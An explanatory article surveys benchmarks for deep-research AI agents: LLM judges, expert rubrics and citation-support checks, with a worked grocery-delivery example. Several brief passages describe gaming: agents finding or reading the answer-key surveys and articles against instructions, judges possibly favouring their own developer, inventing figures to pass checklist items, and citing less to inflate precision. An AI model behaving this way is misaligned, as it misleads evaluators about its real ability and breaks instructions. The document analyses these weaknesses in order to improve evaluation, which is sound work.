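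Du and colleagues also tested other judges. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts 70.89 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70.78 percent, almost the same as Gemini. This is some evidence against a strong bias towards Gemini's own reports, which would probably have made Gemini a noticeably worse judge than the other two. A small bias is harder to rule out, and Gemini led OpenAI by only 1.9 points. A more direct test would be to replace the references with another agent's reports and see whether the ranking changed. The published experiments vary the judge, the criteria and the order of the two reports, but not which agent wrote the reference.

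### The change of judge in 2026

Google planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2026, so the benchmark needed a new judge. Du and colleagues tested three candidates on the 200 reports from the human study and adopted GPT-5.5 on 11 May.

| Judge | Agreement with experts on pairs | Correlation across the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.00% | 0.897 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.33% | 0.901 |
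| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.00% | 0.868 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the 2025 study | 71.33% | 0.995 |

GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts slightly more often than the old judge did on pairs of reports, but all three newer judges agreed with them less on the agents' average scores. This may not mean much, because with only four agents, a change in one agent's average can change the correlation a lot. Still, the evidence that the leaderboard ranks agents correctly is weaker for the new judge than for the old one.

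Different judges can give the same report different scores, so the project separated the two sets of results. It planned to rescore the systems from the original paper, asked other developers to resubmit their reports, and stopped accepting scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro after 1 June. It also changed how it cleans very long reports. The new leaderboard was still being built when the project announced the switch.

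Du and colleagues last announced leading scores under the old judge in April 2026. Xiaoyi DeepResearch had 57.00, Cellcog Max 56.67 and Grep Deep Research 56.23. A score of 57 means Xiaoyi's reports earned roughly a third more points than the references. Since the judge can't give more than 10, the references must have averaged about 7.5 or less in those comparisons. The leading agents may have had little room left to improve against a set of reports from April 2025.

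*WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests software that gives agents a uniform way to read and operate web pages. GPT-5.6 Luna both wrote and judged the reports. The software scored 0.534, and three alternatives scored 0.527 or 0.528. All four used the same model and judge, so the comparison is fair, but the lead is tiny. The 0.534 is not comparable with Xiaoyi's 57.00, because the agent and the judge are both different. The researchers had to block pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, because some contained the reference answers.

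### ReportBench and the references of published surveys

*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the reference lists of survey papers as answer keys. A survey paper reviews the research on a topic, so its reference list shows which sources an expert thought worth including. The ByteDance team found 678 peer-reviewed surveys from 2020 onwards and selected 100 to balance the subjects.

They created the tasks by having a language model read each survey and write a question to which that survey would be the ideal answer. Some questions are a single sentence, while others specify the methods to cover or the journals to use. Each question has a cutoff date so that the agent doesn't cite papers too recent for the survey to have included. In early tests, some agents ignored the date and found the original survey, so the team added an instruction not to cite it.

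ReportBench scores a report by opening every link, identifying which ones lead to scholarly papers, and comparing those papers' titles with the survey's references to calculate precision and recall.

ReportBench also checks the statements in the report:

- For a statement with a citation, a language model looks for the most relevant passage in the source and decides whether the two are consistent. The share that pass is the *match rate*.
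- For a factual statement without a citation, two Gemini models with web access each judge it three times, and the majority decides. Since both models come from Google, they may share some of the same mistakes.

Li and colleagues ran these tests in July 2025:

| System | References per report | Precision | Recall | Match rate | Accuracy of uncited statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.9 | 0.385 | 0.033 | 78.9% | 95.8% |
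| Gemini Deep Research | 32.4 | 0.145 | 0.036 | 72.9% | 92.2% |
| o3 with search | 12.3 | 0.299 | 0.031 | 31.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with search | 6.7 | 0.337 | 0.021 | 73.7% | 92.6% |

The recall figures are very low, but the surveys cite 153 papers on average, so a report with ten references could have a recall of only about 0.065 even if the survey cited all ten. Li and colleagues therefore treat recall as secondary. The two products differ more clearly in precision. OpenAI's reports contained about four of the survey's references and Gemini's about five, but Gemini's cited more than three times as many papers.

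OpenAI's product ran on o3, and the two had similar precision and recall. However, the product made 88 cited statements per report to o3's 16, and a much larger share of the product's statements matched their sources. Li and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added a separate writing stage or trained the model further. They limited o3 to five uses of its search and reading tools, so the comparison is not quite even.

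Even a match rate of 79 percent leaves about 19 cited statements per report that don't match their sources. In one case, OpenAI's agent described a training method correctly but credited it to a researcher who wasn't among the paper's authors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search tools, cited a nonexistent page about counting bus passengers. Uncited statements score higher but aren't necessarily more reliable, because they are checked for truth rather than for support from a particular source.

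### DeepScholar-Bench and related-work sections

In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) give an agent a research paper's abstract and ask it to write the related-work section, which explains how earlier studies bear on the paper. The agent can search only the preprint site arXiv and cannot see anything published after the paper.

The first set has 63 computer science papers from April to June 2025, all accepted at conferences. Their related-work sections cite 23 sources on average, which makes them a more manageable target than a survey that cites 153. Patel and colleagues, at Stanford and Berkeley, plan to release new tasks every month so that models can't have seen the papers in training. A second set, from November 2025, has 200 tasks and includes physics, biology and economics.

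DeepScholar-Bench uses seven measures. The table shows the results for OpenAI's agent and for one version of DeepScholar-ref, an open-source agent that the researchers built with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4:

| Measure | What it calculates | OpenAI Deep Research | DeepScholar-ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | How often an LLM judge prefers the agent's section to the published one | 0.857 | 0.698 |
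| Nugget coverage | Share of the essential facts in the published section that the agent includes | 0.392 | 0.307 |
| Relevance rate | Average relevance of the agent's sources, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.629 | 0.610 |
| Reference coverage | Share of the published section's important references that the agent cites | 0.187 | 0.152 |
| Document importance | Median citation count of the agent's sources divided by that of the published section's, up to 1 | 0.124 | 0.009 |
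| Citation precision | Share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence | 0.399 | 0.944 |
| Claim coverage | Share of sentences fully supported by sources cited there or in a neighbouring sentence | 0.138 | 0.895 |
| Geometric mean | Seventh root of the product of all seven | 0.309 | 0.286 |

OpenAI's agent had the highest overall score in the main test. That score is a geometric mean, which is very sensitive to values near zero, and DeepScholar-ref scored only 0.009 for document importance. This measure depends on whether an agent cited famous papers. Without it, DeepScholar-ref leads with a geometric mean of 0.51, against 0.36 for OpenAI. Readers may reasonably care more about whether the citations support the text, and DeepScholar-ref did far better on that.

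The search tool also affects scores. DeepScholar-ref's overall score rose from 0.286 to 0.334 when it used Parallel's search service, which put it above OpenAI's result in the main test.

To test writing separately from searching, Patel and colleagues gave DeepScholar-ref all the important references from the published section. Its nugget coverage rose from 0.307 to 0.528, so it still missed nearly half of the essential facts even with these papers. By contrast, GPT-4.1 answered almost all the short questions in *BrowseComp-Plus* once it had the supporting documents. Writing a synthesis seems harder than extracting an answer, but the essential facts come from one published section, and another researcher with the same papers might have emphasised different ones. Without a second human-written section, we can't tell how much of the shortfall is a failure by the agent.

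Eleven doctoral students checked some of the LLM judge's decisions. They agreed with the judge on 71 percent of the comparisons of how well sections were organised and, like the judge, usually preferred the AI-written section. The sample was probably small, since all the published percentages for this test are multiples of one seventh. The students also agreed with 83 percent of the judge's decisions about which facts were vital, but this doesn't show whether the judge can tell if a report contains those facts.

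The judge and the students agreed least, at 66 percent, on which references were important. The judge marked as important only about half of the references that the students did. An agent can therefore cite several papers that experts would consider important without improving its reference coverage.

### Good reports that take another route

Two experts could write excellent surveys of the research on grocery delivery that share few references, if one concentrated on route planning and the other on why customers stop ordering.

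If two experts surveyed the same question and one survey were the answer key, ReportBench would treat many of the other survey's references as errors. Longer questions reduce this problem because they specify more of what to cover than a one-sentence question does. Overlap with a published survey is good evidence that an agent found literature that experts use, but a lack of overlap is much harder to interpret. OpenAI's precision of 0.385 would be impressive if two human surveys on the same question typically shared 40 percent of their references, but poor if they shared 90 percent. Li and colleagues don't report how much human surveys overlap.

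DeepScholar-Bench is more forgiving. Its relevance rate gives credit for any relevant source, and its reference coverage leaves out references that the judge marks as ones an author could have omitted or replaced. But nugget coverage still penalises a section that makes different points from the published one, and reference coverage gives no credit for finding an important paper that the published section doesn't cite.

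RACE gives reports the most room to differ from the reference, because its criteria come from the task rather than the reference report. If the reference recommends more delivery vans and the new report makes a better case for customer pick-up, the new report can score higher. But as with any rubric, the argument may score lower than it should if the judge's criteria don't account for pick-up.

A win under RACE is also weak evidence that the report is true. The judge's instructions include the task, the criteria and the two reports, but no sources to check them against. If both reports use the same outdated figure for the cost of a delivery, the judge may well score them equally on it, and the grocery manager wouldn't learn from the scores that the figure is outdated.

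## Reports scored against expert checklists

RACE has a language model decide what a good report should contain. Other benchmarks use a list of criteria that people write or approve before any agent sees the task. An LLM judge then checks each report against the list, usually without comparing it to another report.

### Rubrics with penalties

Some rubrics include *negative criteria*, which describe faults and have negative weights. A report that commits the fault loses points:

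score = sum of (weight × verdict) over all criteria / sum of the positive weights

The verdict is 1 if the description fits the report and 0 if it doesn't. Some benchmarks also allow 0.5 for a partial fit. The denominator leaves out the negative weights, so a report with all the listed merits and none of the listed faults scores 1.

Suppose the grocery manager's question has five criteria, and two agents submit reports:

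| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States what a delivered order costs | +5 | No | Yes |
| Compares own vans with a contractor | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates how many customers want delivery | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a recommendation with conditions | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Assumes that drivers can be self-employed, which a new law forbids | −5 | No | Yes |
| Total, out of 15 | | 10 | 10 |

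Both reports score 10 / 15 = 0.67. The manager could fix Report A by looking up one figure, but Report B's costs depend on an illegal plan. The reports would still tie without the weights, because each gets four of the five criteria right. The manager would need to see the verdict on each criterion to tell them apart.

### Who writes the criteria

For *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people wrote every criterion from scratch. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) took its criteria from articles by experts. For *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, specialists wrote criteria with the help of a language model. For *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 drafted the criteria and experts checked them.

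| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the tasks | Criteria | Judge in the first tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | User forums, question sites and brainstorming | 2,593, about 26 per task | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with one another |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 132 | Published expert articles | 9,430, about 71 per task | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| DRACO | 100 | Requests to Perplexity's research product | 3,934, about 39 per task | Gemini 3 Pro |
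| LiveResearchBench | 100 | Interviews and a survey of users | A separate list for each task, plus 10 questions for all reports | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, averaged |

### Criteria written from scratch

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, report more than 2,800 hours of work on their tasks. One person wrote each task and its criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third made a final check. The team did not use language models in the writing because people who only review a model's list of criteria may stay too close to it.

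The team's "experts" are people with a strong science or engineering background who are good at designing tasks. They worked only on subjects they knew, but their criteria for a historical question still have less authority than a historian's would.

Weights run from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory, and the rest are optional. The rubrics also separate *explicit requirements*, which the user asked for, from *implicit requirements*, which a well-informed person would expect. For example, a good adviser would bring up insurance for the drivers even if the grocery manager didn't ask about it.

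In the 2025 tests, Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7 percent, OpenAI's product 66.4 percent and Perplexity's 56.6 percent. Without partial credit, the scores were 61.5, 59.7 and 48.7 percent. Criteria for implicit requirements and for synthesizing information together accounted for 45 to 50 percent of the failures. This is a share of all failures, not the rate at which agents failed those criteria. Implicit requirements are also one of the two largest categories, so they would account for many failures in any case.

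Longer reports tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini and OpenAI. Sharma and colleagues think this is mainly because longer reports contain more information. They can't rule out that the judge gives higher scores for length itself. Ruling that out would take an experiment that varied the length and kept the information the same.

### Criteria taken from expert articles

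DeepResearch Bench II comes from the USTC group that made DeepResearch Bench. The team looked for published reviews on questions similar to its original 100 tasks and kept 132 with suitable licences. A language model turned each article into a task and a list of criteria, then scored the article against that list. If the article met fewer than 90 percent of the criteria for information or analysis, the model started again. Annotators then removed faulty and redundant criteria, and specialists spent more than 400 hours on the rest.

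These criteria contain the answer. For example, to meet a criterion on why small cities lose workers, a report has to name the particular cause that the article found, whereas another rubric might only require it to give reasons. Li and colleagues prefer this because a judge without knowledge of the subject can't tell whether a plausible reason is correct, but it can compare the report with the stated answer. All criteria count equally, and there are no penalties.

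In tests of products available in November 2025, OpenAI's o3-based product met 45.4 percent of the criteria, Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research 44.6 percent and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch 29.9 percent. OpenAI's product met 89 percent of the presentation criteria but only 40 percent of the information recall criteria.

Li and colleagues interpret the low totals as a large gap between agents and human experts. However, each article does well on its criteria because they were drawn from it. A second expert who had never read the article would also miss some of the criteria, so the scores probably overstate the gap between agents and experts in general.

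Agents can also find the source articles online. The task instructions forbid this, and the scorer gives no credit for a correct point that cites the article. But the team can't block pages inside commercial products, and an agent could read the article without citing it.

More recent scores come from Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, compared its own agent with three products in September:

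| System | ResearchRubrics | DeepResearch Bench II |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 79.83 | 51.35 |
| ChatGPT, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.21 | 47.16 |
| Claude, with Claude Opus 5 | 72.91 | 48.18 |
| Gemini, with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 64.92 | 46.72 |

Meituan had used subsets of both benchmarks while studying its agent's design, which may have given LongCat an advantage. The averages also leave out missing reports, and Claude's ResearchRubrics score came from an outside source that Meituan couldn't check task by task. Progress on DeepResearch Bench II looks modest. When GPT-5.5 judged both, OpenAI's o3 product scored 43.0, about four points below the current ChatGPT. Mercor's undated *DeepResearch Bench II* page gives a top score of 56.1 percent on 130 of the tasks.

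LongCat's design suits this kind of test. Before the research starts, several agents draft a detailed plan of the questions each section should answer, in effect guessing what the checklist will cover. With the previous LongCat model, this system scored 48.7 on DeepResearch Bench II, compared with 33.1 for a simpler agent. Meituan admits that the reports can be long, dense or repetitive, and a checklist with dozens of items on content and few on style does little to discourage this.

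### Tasks adapted from real requests

Perplexity began with 1,000 difficult English requests that users had sent to its research product in September and October 2025. It treated a request as difficult if the user had disliked the previous answer or seemed unhappy afterwards. A language model removed personal details and then made the requests longer and more precise. For example, it turned a string of keywords about industrial automation into a four-part question about Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, with named companies and preferred sources.

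Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, helped write the criteria. After a second specialist approved a rubric, Perplexity tested its own product on the task. If the product scored above 90 percent, the rubric went back to its author, which happened for about 45 percent of the tasks.

About half of *DRACO*'s criteria check facts, and 415 of the 3,934 deduct points. Most penalties outside medicine are between −10 and −25, but the penalty for a dangerous medical recommendation can be −500. No single criterion earns more than 20 points, so one such penalty will usually cancel all the points a report earns elsewhere. *DRACO* counts negative totals as zero.

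The first results, from February 2026, include scores from three judges:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 50.4 |
| Perplexity, with Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8 | 70.1 | 42.7 |
| Google's Gemini Deep Research | 59.0 | 61.4 | 37.8 |
| OpenAI's product, with o3 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 31.7 |
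| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7 | 58.7 | 31.9 |
| OpenAI's product, with o4-mini | 41.9 | 41.7 | 25.3 |

Perplexity's product scored highest on presentation (90.3 percent) and much lower on factual accuracy (67.9 percent). Harvard D3, a research institute, points out that non-specialists find errors hardest to spot in a polished report.

Perplexity built this benchmark and finished first on it. Some of its choices made the test harder for its own product, such as using requests from dissatisfied users and revising rubrics on which the product did well. Other choices may have helped the product. The tasks match what Perplexity's users ask, so the company can improve its product on the same kind of request. Perplexity also added the kind of detail that accompanied successful answers on its own service. Its product led under all three judges, which is some evidence that the result doesn't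 depend on the choice of judge, but a test by someone without a competing product would be more convincing.

Developers have since reported higher scores for their own models. Steel.dev's June 2026 list includes Anthropic's figures of 86.4 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 80.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, and MiniMax's 73.2 percent for its M3 model. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all three, so these scores can't be compared directly with Perplexity's 70.5, which came from a different judge. Opus 4.8 scored 58.8 percent when OpenRouter tested it with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge. Part of that 22-point difference may come from the setup, since Anthropic ran the model at maximum effort with a budget of a million tokens. The list predates Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic introduced in July (*System Card*, 2026).

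### A different method for each quality

LiveResearchBench has tasks whose answers change over time. Some contain a placeholder that the software replaces with the test date, so an agent can't rely on what its model learned in training. To make the tasks precise, Wang and colleagues used two research products to generate clarifying questions, and experts added the missing details. The benchmark took more than 1,500 hours of human work.

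The team scores six qualities, because a method that works for one may not work for another:

| Quality | Scoring method |
|---|---|
| Presentation | Ten pass-or-fail questions, the same for every report |
| Coverage | A pass-or-fail checklist for each task |
| Consistency | 100 for no contradictions within the report, and roughly 10 points less for every two that the judge finds |
| Citation association | 100 if every major claim has a citation, with similar deductions for those that don't |
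| Depth of analysis | A comparison with a report on the same task by Open Deep Research, an open-source agent |
| Citation accuracy | The number of bad links and unsupported claims |

To compare depth, the judge gives each report up to five points on each of five aspects, such as how well it weighs trade-offs. The judge then scores both again in reverse order, because judges may favour whichever report comes first. A lead of more than one point out of 25 counts as a win.

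The 2025 tests covered 17 systems. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, had the highest average over the first four qualities (73.7), followed by GPT-5 with web search (73.1). Two lower-scoring systems repeated the pattern of the grocery example. OpenAI's o3 product and Claude Sonnet 4 had similar averages (62.9 and 62.3), but OpenAI's covered far more of what the tasks asked for (scoring 85.0 against 49.2) and left many more claims without citations (scoring 30.9 against 50.8). Only two systems beat Open Deep Research on depth. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of these systems were good at collecting information but weak at drawing insights from it.

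The coverage checklists test whether a report includes particular information. One item checks whether the report gives the size of a market in 2024 and 2025, but the item has no reference figures, so an agent that invents a number could pass. The checklists leave out answers because the questions are live and stored answers would soon be out of date. DeepResearch Bench II takes the opposite approach.

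Three other benchmarks use checklists. ResearcherBench covers only AI research and has about 14 expert-written criteria per task, according to Sharma and colleagues. Dr. Bench, according to *DEER* (2025), which calls it RigorousBench, has two levels of human-written criteria and also checks a report's citations against a list of trusted sources. In that check, a report gets no credit for citing an equally good source that isn't on the list. FINDER combines its checklist with an analysis of agents' failures.

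### Correct findings that nobody expected

All these benchmarks depend on experts being able to say in advance what a good answer contains. Suppose an agent discovers that the only delivery contractor in the grocery chain's region will lose its cold store next spring. If no criterion covers this finding, it adds nothing to the score. It may even lower the score, because ResearchRubrics has penalties for tangents and a judge could mistake the finding for one.

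One response is to write more open criteria. For recommendations, *LifeSearch* checks how thoroughly a report compares the options and whether it respects the user's constraints, so different recommendations can pass. A criterion such as "identifies a risk that could reverse the recommendation" would give credit for the cold store, but also for an invented closure unless the judge could check it. Criteria that contain the answer avoid this problem, but they also reject unexpected findings that are true.

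Another reply is to draw on more experts. *RubricAtlas* collects the kinds of analysis that recur across many expert reports and uses them as criteria, so a rubric doesn't depend on what one author happened to include. This should reduce accidental omissions, but it can't do much for unusual findings, because the criteria are designed to capture what experts have in common.

*DRACO* partly avoids the problem by keeping only requests for which several experts would agree on what makes a good answer. This makes the assumption more plausible for the remaining tasks, but the filter would probably remove the grocery manager's question, on which competent consultants can disagree. *DRACO* also acknowledges that its rewritten requests may be more detailed than what people normally ask.

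### Criteria that fail together

Adding up criteria counts each one separately, although many depend on one another. DeepResearch Bench II requires a criterion for every important number. If a source article has a table with ten years of sales figures, an agent that misses the table could fail ten criteria and lose as much as it would for missing ten separate arguments. The score therefore depends partly on how finely the benchmark divides the material into criteria. It is also less precise than the total of 9,430 criteria implies, because the benchmark has only 132 tasks.

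Checklist designers try to remove duplicate criteria. For *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a consultant with more than 15 years' experience checked that the general criteria didn't overlap and that together they covered the quality of a consulting report. This prevents the same point from being counted twice, but a report can still fail several criteria for the same reason. For example, a report that leaves out the cost of an order will probably fail both "states the cost of an order" and "estimates the profit from delivery".

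*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from ServiceNow's DRBench, builds these connections into the score. It uses Wikipedia to construct trees of related knowledge, and each criterion corresponds to one relation in a tree. The score is the geometric mean of breadth, measured across the main branches, and depth, measured along connected chains. A report with 0.80 for breadth and 0.40 for depth would get √(0.80 × 0.40) = 0.57. The best of 16 agents scored 57.04 percent. Separate breadth and depth scores show more clearly where a report fell short, but an automated process writes the 44,102 criteria, so the method loses some of the expert judgment that motivated checklists.

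### How consistently judges apply the criteria

A judge that scores the same reports again gives nearly the same average. In *DRACO*, the standard deviation over five grading runs was at most 0.4 points. Individual verdicts are less stable, and Meituan warns that a judge may give the same text a different verdict. Such errors tend to cancel out over thousands of criteria, so they matter more for a single report than for a leaderboard.

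Changing the judge matters much more. The top four systems keep their order under all three judges, and *DRACO* describes its ranking as stable, but OpenAI's o3 product was 5.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and 9.3 points behind with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet gave both plain Claude models over 10 points more than Gemini did, but gave Gemini Deep Research only 2.4 points more. Judges may prefer systems from their own developer, although with so few systems the differences could have other causes.

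Sharma and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of nine people on 303 reports. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict), was 0.72 to 0.76 for pass-or-fail verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with partial credit, so they argue that partial credit adds ambiguity. That may be true, but three possible verdicts are harder to match than two, and the comparison doesn't show that the final scores got worse.

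The wording of the criteria also affected agreement on pass-or-fail verdicts. Adding short examples raised agreement by one to three points, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by about 20, evidently because the added detail changed their intended meaning.

In DeepResearch Bench II, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict as human annotators 91.75 percent of the time, but the test used only ten reports. It did about as well when it checked 50 criteria at once as when it checked 10, which suggests that the verdicts in a batch don't influence one another much. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 88.36 percent of the time. The benchmark has since switched to GPT-5.5 as its judge, which wasn't part of this test.

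Wang and colleagues found that a single rating from 0 to 10 matched human judgment less than 60 percent of the time. The judges tended to overlook errors in reports that made a good overall impression, which is a strong argument for asking many small questions instead. For the coverage checklists, the team reports 100 percent agreement on 72 questions, but this figure is generous. The human expert first answered each question alone, then read the judges' reasons and chose the closest judge. Choosing either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 counted as agreement. On the presentation questions, the same method gave 98.3 percent for the pair but 85 percent for GPT-5 alone, and GPT-5 supplies half of the final score.

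## Whether citations support the statements attached to them

The grocery manager could test a report without a reference report or a rubric by opening its links and reading the pages. Citation checks automate this. They measure *citation support*, which is whether the cited source backs the statement attached to it, and they usually take four steps:

1. *Extract.* A program splits the report into single factual statements.
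2. *Pair.* It matches each statement with the web address cited for it.
3. *Fetch.* It downloads the text of each cited page.
4. *Judge.* An LLM judge reads the statement and the page and decides whether the page supports the statement.

Pairing statements with citations requires deciding how much text each citation covers. If a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end, the citation could cover the whole paragraph or only the last sentence. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) apply it to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. Language models often do use one citation for several sentences, but under this rule a citation meant only for the last sentence can be marked as failing to support the other three.

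### Three measures and a ten-statement report

Suppose the grocery report makes ten statements:

| | Statement | Cited page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A delivered order costs $14 on average | Industry survey with the same figure | Supported |
| 2 | Online orders are 12 percent of sales in the region | Trade article with the same figure, which is wrong | Supported |
| 3 | The largest rival charges $6.99 per delivery | The rival's price list | Supported |
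| 4 | Two nearby chains stopped delivering in 2025 | News story about both | Supported |
| 5 | A van costs $900 a month to lease | A leasing company's price list | Supported |
| 6 | Contractors' fees rose 8 percent because of fuel prices | Article that gives the rise but no cause | Partly supported |
| 7 | Most customers want same-day delivery | Survey about clothing | Not supported |
| 8 | A pick-up order costs half as much as a delivered one | Page that doesn't load | Unknown |
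| 9 | The chain can use self-employed drivers | None | Not checked |
| 10 | Delivery breaks even at 40 orders a day | None | Not checked |

- *Citation precision*, or citation accuracy, is the share of cited statements that their sources support: 5 / 8 = 0.63.
- *Citation recall* is the share of statements that have a citation: 8 / 10 = 0.80.
- The *number of supported citations* is 5.

The precision figure depends on how the benchmark treats statements 6 and 8. Half credit for statement 6 raises it to 5.5 / 8 = 0.69, and leaving out statement 8, whose cited page doesn't load, raises it further to 5.5 / 7 = 0.79. A stricter version of recall counts only the statements that a cited source supports, which would give 5 / 10 = 0.50. DeepScholar-Bench's claim coverage is a measure of this kind.

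An agent can also raise its precision by citing less. If it dropped the link to the clothing survey, precision would rise from 5/8 to 5/7, or 0.71, but the unsupported statement would still be in the report. Recall would fall to 0.70, which is a good reason to publish both scores.

### What DeepResearchGym measures

DeepResearchGym, which *DRBench* cites as a factual accuracy benchmark, consists of a frozen web and a scoring method.

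The frozen web has two collections of English documents. One dates from 2022 and favours frequently visited sites, and the other has more than 180 million documents from a crawl in late 2024. Ning and colleagues built the search engine from public components, so the ranking of results stays fixed along with the pages, whereas the ranking in RetroSearch can change.

The questions come from the logs of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An existing dataset had collected about 96,000 queries after which users opened several pages. Ning and colleagues used the 1,000 test queries with the most opened pages. GPT-4.1 mini judges each report on six measures:

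- *Key-point recall*: a language model lists the main points of the pages that users opened, and the score is the share of those points that the report contains.
- *Key-point contradiction*: the share of those points that the report contradicts.
- *Citation precision*: the average over cited claims, with 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.
- *Citation recall*: the share of claims with at least one citation.
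- *Clarity* and *insight*: ratings of the writing and the analysis.

These are some of the 2025 results, in percent. "Own" means the system's usual commercial search, and "Gym" means the 2022 collection:

| System and search | Key-point recall | Contradiction | Citation precision | Citation recall | Clarity | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's research model, own | 72.5 | 1.12 | 55.7 | 99.2 | 89.5 | 89.3 |
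| OpenAI's GPT-4 search preview, own | 40.0 | 1.69 | 57.7 | 56.1 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| GPT Researcher, own | 60.6 | 1.52 | 89.1 | 94.3 | 86.4 | 81.5 |
| GPT Researcher, Gym | 64.7 | 1.42 | 85.4 | 90.8 | 83.7 | 78.0 |
| OpenDeepSearch, own | 32.9 | 0.97 | 85.9 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 47.0 |
| OpenDeepSearch, Gym | 42.8 | 0.84 | 81.3 | 94.8 | 61.5 | 49.5 |

Perplexity's model covered the most key points and cited a source for almost every claim, but its precision was poor. Ning and colleagues noticed that commercial systems often attach a citation to a whole section instead of a specific claim, and sometimes cite pages that a program can't fully download. OpenDeepSearch, by contrast, supported its claims well but produced thin reports.

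Of the six measures, only key-point contradiction has much to do with whether statements are true. It can reveal a false statement, but only if one of the opened pages covers the same point and is itself correct. Citation precision compares a claim with its source, citation recall doesn't require the source to be relevant, and key-point recall measures coverage.

The contradiction score also favours systems that write very little. Search-R1, which gives short answers, and an agent from Hugging Face both contradicted 0.81 percent of the key points. But Search-R1's answers included only 5.5 percent of the points, while the Hugging Face agent's included 33 percent. Of the points that each system either included or contradicted, Search-R1 contradicted about 13 percent (0.81 / (5.52 + 0.81)) and the Hugging Face agent about 2 percent.

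To validate the scores, seven annotators compared pairs of reports on 210 queries, with three annotators per query. Their choices agreed closely with both citation precision and citation recall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for each (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). However, the annotators picked the better report overall and didn't judge individual citations. The result therefore shows that the reports they preferred tended to have better citation scores, but it doesn't show that the judge was right about whether individual citations supported their statements. All seven annotators were co-authors, though they didn't know which system wrote which report. The team left key-point contradiction out of this test because it produced too many ties.

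When systems switched from their own search to DeepResearchGym's frozen copy of the web, their average scores changed little, but citation scores on single queries changed a lot. This is because different pages lead an agent to make different claims. DeepResearchGym is therefore better suited to comparing systems over many queries than to judging one report.

### FACT and the trade-off between count and accuracy

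Du and colleagues check the citations in DeepResearch Bench with FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness). Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts each statement and the URL it cites. If several statements cite the same page for exactly the same fact, it keeps one. It then checks each remaining statement against the downloaded page and labels it "support" or "not support".

FACT reports two figures. *Citation accuracy* is the share of supported pairs in each report, averaged over all tasks, with 0 for a report that cites nothing. *Effective citations* is the average number of supported pairs per task. The last column below is an estimate from the other two:

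| System, April and May 2025 | Supported citations per task | Citation accuracy | Unsupported citations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 111.21 | 81.44% | about 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 40.79 | 77.96% | about 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 32.48 | 93.68% | about 2 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 31.26 | 90.24% | about 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 8.15 | 83.59% | about 2 |

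Gemini produced more than three times as many supported citations as Perplexity, but also about seven times as many unsupported ones. A manager who wants leads to follow up might prefer Gemini's report, while one who plans to forward the report unchecked should probably prefer Perplexity's. Counting supported citations favors longer reports, since a report that supports 100 trivial facts scores higher than one that supports 30 important ones.

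The accuracy figure weights every task equally. If an agent has two citations in one report, both supported, and 100 in another, 50 of them supported, its accuracy is (100% + 50%) / 2 = 75%, although only 52 of its 102 citations are supported.

Du and colleagues compared the judge with people on 100 pairs. The judge agreed with 96 percent of the human "support" verdicts and 92 percent of the "not support" verdicts, which is good enough for averages. But if 80 percent of citations are sound, the judge will wrongly reject 3.2 percent of all citations (0.80 × 0.04) and correctly reject 18.4 percent (0.20 × 0.92). About one in seven flagged citations would then be sound, so a reader should check a flagged citation before deleting the statement.

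### Checking every statement against every source

FACT tests only the page that a statement cites. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests each statement against every source listed in the answer. It uses two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources the statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. Comparing them distinguishes a statement with a misplaced citation from one that no listed source supports. A citation is misplaced if, for example, the grocery report cites the clothing survey for a statement about groceries that a different listed source supports.

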